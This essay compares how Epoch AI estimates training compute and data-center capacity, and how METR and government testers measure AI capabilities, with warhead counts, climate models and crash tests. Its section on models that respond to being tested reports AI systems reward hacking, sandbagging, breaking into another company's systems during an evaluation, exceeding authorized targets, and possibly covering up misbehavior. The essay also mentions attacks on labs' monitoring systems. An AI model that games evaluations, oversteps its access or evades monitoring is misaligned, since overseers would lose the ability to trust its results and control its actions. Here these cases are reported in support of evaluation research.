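Providers' own explanations of why they are trusted deserve some suspicion. In 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists recalled its 2010 success, it cited the estimate from its unpublished draft and left out the published one, which looked less accurate. Global Change Data Lab says it protects its reputation with strict standards for sourcing and editorial review. That may well be true, but the World Bank could have made a similar claim in 2019, citing its published method, thousands of local experts and three-stage data review.

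## AI trend data: Epoch AI compared with warhead counts

AI developers often keep the scale of their computing secret, so outsiders have to infer it, much as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) infers the number of warheads. Epoch AI infers and publishes these figures. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, calls the data work "a full-on open-source intelligence program" in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), a description that would also fit the Nuclear Notebook.

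### What Epoch AI counts and the rules it sets itself

Epoch AI lists more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950, with their training compute, size and cost where it can find or estimate them. Its other databases cover more than 500 computing clusters, the sales and owners of AI chips, large data centers, and the revenue, funding and staff of AI companies. Epoch AI takes many figures directly from companies and research papers and estimates others.

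Data on company finances has the same problems of definition as data on COVID-19 tests did. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy AI through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only the share it receives as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, OpenAI would report $80 in revenue and Anthropic would report $100.

Anyone may reuse the data if they credit Epoch AI, and most of it can be downloaded. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organization does not lobby, recommend policies, or take a position on whether AI progress is good for the world. These limits are stricter than the ones FAS follows. Epoch AI will still point out what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule based on training compute would cover, and add that keeping the number small would mean raising the threshold.

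Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, investors and governments, and invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. A critic could object that charts of rapid AI growth might raise the value of those shares, though any one chart probably has little effect.

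OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test, and was the only AI company with access to it as of June 2025. Epoch AI had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, which Sevilla later called a mistake. SIPRI and FAS have no comparable tie to the governments whose weapons they count, although SIPRI takes grants from some of them.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

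The first method counts the operations a model needs in order to learn. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies a number by each of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and adds up the results. That is two operations per parameter. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The total is six:

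training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and for those the formula should include only the parameters in use.

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta may well have used the same formula, though, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

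The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they lose time waiting for data and for one another. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reported a utilization of 38% to 43%. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey that has since been extended, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, or about 111 billion chip-seconds. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision Meta used. Multiplying the chip-seconds, peak speed and utilization gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

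That is 10% to 24% more than Meta's own figure. Some of the chip-hours probably added nothing to the finished model. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. Two methods with different inputs still gave fairly close results, which is better evidence than the first method's exact match.

In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the chip method usually requires a guess at utilization, which typically ranges from 30% to 50% for large training runs. For Llama, that range would have produced estimates from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations. In a study of what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

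### When a developer publishes neither input

The errors multiply when several inputs are unknown. Suppose news reports suggest that a company used 20,000 to 40,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, with utilization between 30% and 50%. The highest estimate of compute is almost seven times the lowest, even if everyone agrees on the type of chip.

Epoch AI gives each model one of three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows each range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

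| Grade | Possible error | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | The developer reported the figure or nearly all the inputs |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | Some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | Plausible ranges for unreported inputs |

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 its lowest confidence grade, because it had to rely on secondhand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware. Even an entry graded "Confident" can be off by a factor of three, though figures that developers report directly are usually much more accurate. By comparison, FAS's recent estimates of the American warhead stockpile were off by 1% to 3%.

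If a developer releases almost nothing except the model itself, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and training compute are both known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. These estimates cannot be used to study whether more compute leads to better scores, because the method depends on that being true. Epoch AI labels these entries so that researchers can leave them out.

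Large errors matter less for long trends. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that pace it grows 625-fold in four years, so errors of a factor of three in individual models won't hide the trend, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of two models from the same year.

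The trend may be getting harder to follow, though. In 2026 the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth has continued, someone has probably trained a larger model without publishing enough information to estimate its training compute.

### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Data centers are easier to observe than training runs because they are large, need permits, and have to get rid of a lot of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization estimates a building's computing power from the cooling equipment outside it. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used this method in November 2026 on a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

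They bought satellite photographs of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in one zone had few or no cooling towers, so they concluded that those buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

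Next they looked for signs that the buildings were running. One photograph showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored ghost images around the fans indicated that the blades were turning. Three of the buildings seemed to be operating. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government notice that Huawei had filed for acceptance of the completed building around September 23, and allows three more months to install the servers.

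The last steps depend more on assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that servers fill about 76% of the available racks, the rate reported for the surrounding district, which leaves 170 megawatts in the three operating buildings. Nobody can see the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their type from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Since a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

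The calculations are public, so a reader who doubts the 76% figure can substitute another. Assuming every rack is full, for example, raises the estimate to about 107,000. Readers can adjust SIPRI's item-by-item estimate of Chinese military spending in the same way, but they cannot do this with information FAS gets from private conversations with officials.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910C chips available. This shows that their estimate is possible, but the check is weak because Epoch AI also estimated the sales and had already used them to decide which chips were in the buildings.

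The main finding is more certain than the exact number. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. It would still have about 8 times as much if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range.

Chinese official figures don't settle the matter. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a Xinhua report in People's Daily, put Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, where a petaflop is a million billion operations a second. If that total is in 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, it equals about 183,000 H100s, and if it is in 16-bit operations, about twice as many. Cottier and Bye think another campus in the region, at Ulanqab, probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger. The two sites would then make up nearly all of the region's capacity on the 8-bit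 reading, so the 16-bit reading seems more likely.

This work resembles the search for Chinese missile silos, and some of the same people are involved. The Federation of American Scientists published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's data center project and thanks Matt Korda of the Nuclear Notebook. Outside observers can learn more about a data center than about a closed silo because running chips produce heat, but the heat indicates only how much power the chips draw, not what they are computing.

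Some data centers are hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### Are chips like plutonium?

People who propose international controls on AI often compare its chips to fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the similarities. Both are expensive and have civilian and military uses, inspectors can count both, and a few suppliers control the production of each. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company.

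A stock of chips sets an upper limit, as a stock of plutonium does, but training a model doesn't use up the chips the way a bomb uses up its plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that chips do the processing and data is the material they process. In that respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself.

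The limit on chips therefore limits operations per month. If every chip at Horinger worked on one training run at 40% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision, the campus could match the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about two weeks, and Grok 4 in about six months. A stock of plutonium, by contrast, limits the total number of warheads a country can build, however long it waits.

Memory is a closer parallel, because high-bandwidth memory built into one AI chip can't be used in another. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Huawei's smaller supply limits how many AI chips it can make, whatever it announces.

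In both cases, the maximum can be far above what anyone has built. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than training the most advanced models, so assuming that all AI chips train those models would be the same mistake as assuming that all of Israel's plutonium went into weapons. Horinger likely serves many customers, and photographs cannot show whether its chips are training a large model or answering questions for a bank.

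### Checking the estimates against later disclosures

Epoch AI's best confirmed figures are for cooling. At Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, less than 1% above the estimate.

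Where Epoch AI had less direct evidence for comparison, its power estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But its researchers had found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model using those same reference values. As with a climate model that reproduces past temperatures, this agreement is weak evidence of how well the model will do on new cases. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that its power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

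In one clear failure, the model implied 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size. Epoch AI later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its researchers noticed the error because the figure was so unrealistic, so a smaller mistake of the same kind might have entered the database.

The Federation of American Scientists compares Epoch AI's estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. The estimate was right, but its range was so wide that it was very likely to include the published figure.

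OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, and estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses these figures as an input, which improves its estimate but means they can't also be used to test it. Norris and Kristensen did much the same when they used official hints about the American stockpile.

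None of these cases tests Epoch AI's hardest estimates, which are of the training compute behind secretive companies' models. These are the figures people cite most, and the one for GPT-4 still depends on secondhand reports. Nothing has tested them the way the American government's release of its warhead totals tested outside estimates of its arsenal.

### Where the comparison with warheads fails

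Companies hold most of the secrets about AI, and unlike defense ministries, they hide some facts from competitors but advertise others to investors. FAS found an example in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August. Outsiders who count warheads have reason to worry that they are missing some that a government has hidden, but a company seeking investors may want them to overcount.

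Companies also have to reveal things that governments don't. Some of this information is in permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership uses Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it had to break down its spending. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. The filing is a valuable check on estimates of what companies spend, but converting dollars into operations requires more assumptions.

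AI has no counterpart to the warhead declarations under New START. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with a lot of preparation, verifying a treaty on AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was. That preparation would include finding affordable ways for inspectors to check hardware without learning the owner's secrets.

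Another difference is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then be as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10^26 three years earlier. A stored warhead doesn't become more destructive as weapons research advances. The price of running a model is a rough sign of how fast AI is changing. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware and competition also contribute.

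A count of training operations also measures danger less directly than a count of warheads does. Every warhead is a weapon, but a large training run may use the same kind of arithmetic to produce a weather model, a coding assistant or something that helps people attack computer networks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Hickey (2024), who drew on a nuclear missile treaty to argue that verification will require ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Tests of what models can do measure danger more directly, though they have their own problems.

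Copying further weakens training compute as a measure. Stealing a warhead moves it to a new owner without changing the world total, whereas stealing a model's parameters creates a second copy that adds nothing to the world's training compute.

### How the numbers travel

Epoch AI's figures reach many readers through other organizations, including Our World in Data. In Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work (Epoch AI, 2026), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford says that colleagues at the Stanford AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, use Epoch AI's material extensively. The review also lists mentions by the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's method of converting different chips into H100-equivalents for its own count.

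A reader who sees the same training figure in Our World in Data and the AI Index may mistake the two for separate confirmations, though both got it from Epoch AI. SIPRI and FAS present the same problem because they share a warhead team. Uncertainty can also be lost when the figures are charted, because a point looks the same whether its grade is "Confident" or "Speculative".

The evidence that rival camps trust Epoch AI's data is encouraging but limited. The 2025 review quotes Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who says Epoch AI is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. The review is Epoch AI's own publication, and most of the praise that FAS quotes likewise comes from FAS's own publication.

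Some legal obligations now depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2025 California law on the most advanced models uses a threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two. Legislators can use Epoch AI's estimates, which have no legal force, to see roughly how many developers a threshold would cover.

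These estimates are much less useful for deciding whether a secretive company has crossed a threshold. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 falls between the two thresholds, but if its grade is "Speculative", the true figure could be below the European threshold or above the Californian one. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the Act, hired Epoch AI for technical consultations in 2026. The Office can also ask developers for the actual figures. If it published some of them, even years later, outsiders could check Epoch AI's estimates for secretive companies.

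## AI capability tests: METR and government testers compared with climate models and crash tests

Training compute measures what a developer put into a model, but two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do, so someone has to test them. METR and the British and American government testers do this for AI, much as IIHS crash-tests cars. METR's best-known result is also somewhat like a climate projection, because it is a trend that people extend into the future.

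### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests produce a percentage, which means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

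METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

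METR then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools that the people had. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × number of doublings from the horizon to the task's length))

If a task's length equals the model's horizon, it is zero doublings away, so the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model should succeed about 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. The chance reaches 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes, so this model's horizon is an hour at a 50% success rate but only about 12 minutes at 80%.

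The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

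### The latest results and their error ranges

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

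The table also includes two results from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
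| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | Faisal |

Going from 110 minutes to a 40-hour week is about four and a half doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would have taken about 31 months, but it took about 19.

The individual horizons are much less certain than they look in the table. For Opus 4.6, the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks, that it had often guessed how long people would need for them, and that the model could already do nearly everything in the set. When a model passes almost every task, the results hardly show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November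 update added much longer ones, but their lengths are also estimates, so the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is approximate.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for the longest horizons. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. SIPRI's measure of arms transfers is also better for trends than for levels.

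### Disputes over the tasks and the people

Several critics object that METR has too few tasks of the lengths that matter most. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but according to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set were that long. With so few, a developer might noticeably raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls the evaluation valuable but says its error ranges are too wide to separate models that obviously differ in ability.

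METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. The new set had 31 long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them, mostly because of the cost (METR, 2026). If three people each attempted 30 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person, and some attempts would fail.

The choice of people is also disputed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's description partly supports this, since most of the people it hires attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Slower workers would have made every task count as longer, which would have raised every model's horizon.

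But METR thinks its times are probably too long for a different reason. The people it hires have never seen the project before, and somebody who did the same work regularly would finish sooner. ErnestScribbler found a third problem, which is that METR leaves out failed attempts. If most people fail a task and one expert finishes it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

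These errors bias the results in different directions, and nobody knows their combined size. ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would barely affect the doubling time unless METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

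METR largely accepts the complaint that its tasks are unrealistic. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Epoch AI is more cautious about how far recent gains extend. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers.

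A harder problem is that a doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

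*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability has this fault. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whether the day is cold or hot, but no unit of AI ability works like that. If that's right, the straight line on METR's chart shows that the horizon is growing exponentially, but it can't show whether capability is too.

One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, but stood by the core results. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, which lets outsiders recalculate the horizons.

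### Testers need the developer's permission

IIHS can buy any car from a dealer, and climate groups build their own models. Anyone can pay to use an AI model once it is public, but a tester needs the developer's permission to test it earlier. Early testing matters because governments may want to know about dangerous abilities before release, and companies use some of their strongest models internally first.

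METR has tried to avoid also depending on AI companies for money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of companies that develop frontier models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it assesses. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, so the two are not entirely separate sources.

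The terms of access vary from test to test. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. METR ran a few tests but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was therefore more of an assessor than a tester, as IIHS would be if it had to rate a new car mostly from the maker's own crash data.

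METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

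Giving testers more access can also mean that the public sees less of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a lot of internal information to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and the agreement let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

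Readers of that assessment have to trust METR, much as readers of the Nuclear Notebook have to trust its private conversations with officials. The list of what is missing at least shows readers which conclusions they can't check. Some reports are less heavily redacted. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

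There is some evidence that METR will criticize companies that give it access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from another organization. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

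This record shows that METR can be critical, but a company that disliked the criticism could still decline the next test. METR acknowledged early on, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its work as an outside evaluator depended partly on how keen companies were to take part.

Like METR, government testers at first relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. In August 2024 the American body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also began by testing unreleased models with the companies' cooperation. Unlike METR, a government can pass a law requiring access, but a voluntary agreement gives it little more power over a company than a charity has.

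### What would count as a check

Climate projections can eventually be checked against measured temperatures, and most of the old ones did fairly well. The nearest equivalent for AI is to forecast a time horizon and later compare it with the measured one. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The work-week horizon reported in November is near the top of Cotra's range and about twice what the old trend implied.

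This comparison tests only whether people can predict scores on METR's tasks, not whether the scores predict anything else, such as AI's effect on real work, which most people who cite the chart care about. Kwa and colleagues were careful to make their forecast conditional, writing that if their results carried over to real projects, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

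So far, AI test results seem to carry over only partly to real work. SWE-bench is a popular test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or violated the project's conventions.

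OpenAI found that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week on METR's tasks.

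Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap. At 80% success, the horizons Naam used for METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam took those horizons, which METR had not measured, from an extrapolation based on the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the true gap could be considerably smaller.

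Part of the gap probably comes from how each side measures the length of a task. If an outsider needs ten hours for a job an experienced employee could do in two, METR would call it a ten-hour task, and a company estimating its own staff's time would call it a two-hour one. The rest may reflect what METR's tasks leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

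METR's November update also tested models on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports, however, that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

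Another approach is to measure how much AI helps the people who use it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't compare either model with working unaided. But random assignment makes it likely that the choice of model caused the difference in the researchers' work, which benchmark scores can't establish.

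Nobody has yet checked AI tests the way Hausfather and colleagues checked climate models. That would require comparing many AI models' scores at release with how much each model later helped with the same kind of work. OpenAI's figures for March and October are a start, but they come from one company reporting on its own product.

### How benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after software developers screened them for faults. For a while it was the standard benchmark for programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

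These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems. If faulty tests reject ten of its correct solutions, it scores 70. If it has also memorized answers to ten problems it couldn't otherwise solve, it scores 80, which matches its real ability only by luck. Near the top of the scale, a small gain may mean only that a model has learned what the faulty tests expect.

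Other benchmarks have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither test can now show much further improvement. METR (2026) had the same trouble in June 2026 when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

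IIHS's older crash test stayed useful for years before it became too easy, whereas METR had to enlarge its set of tasks twice in 2026.

Publishing AI test questions can gradually make the results less reliable, because a model that has seen a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Crash tests don't have this problem, since a carmaker that knows exactly where the barrier will be still has to build a car that withstands the impact. METR therefore keeps some tasks private and requires the services that run models for it not to retain the data. Outsiders can recalculate METR's results but can't check every question for mistakes, whereas SIPRI earned trust partly by using open sources.

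### Models that respond to being tested

Warheads and the climate don't react to being measured, but some cars have been programmed to. Volkswagen made diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, whereas an AI model could learn from its training to recognize a test without anyone intending it, and the developer might not know.

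A model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is by behaving more carefully, or less capable than it is by holding back on a test of dangerous skills. A model can also look more capable than it is by getting a high score without doing the task, for example by reading the answers from a file that the testers forgot to protect. Researchers call this reward hacking. In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

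METR looks for reward hacking in its own tests. It searches the records using keywords and other AI models, then several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. This works if the cheating leaves evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as other critical security systems.

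Safety tests are harder to correct in this way, because a well-behaved run gives reviewers nothing to flag. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which it may well be, but a model that recognized the evaluation and behaved well only there would get the same score. Access to a model's reasoning, which Anthropic gave METR for Mythos 5.1, can help testers distinguish the two cases if the model writes down that it suspects a test. Otherwise, testers would have to compare the model's behavior in the test with records of its ordinary use, which the developer usually holds.

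## AI assessment panels compared with the IPCC

A government deciding how much to worry about METR's results needs someone to weigh them against other research. The IPCC does this for climate change. Two efforts now do it for AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the report and co-chairs the panel.

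### The International AI Safety Report

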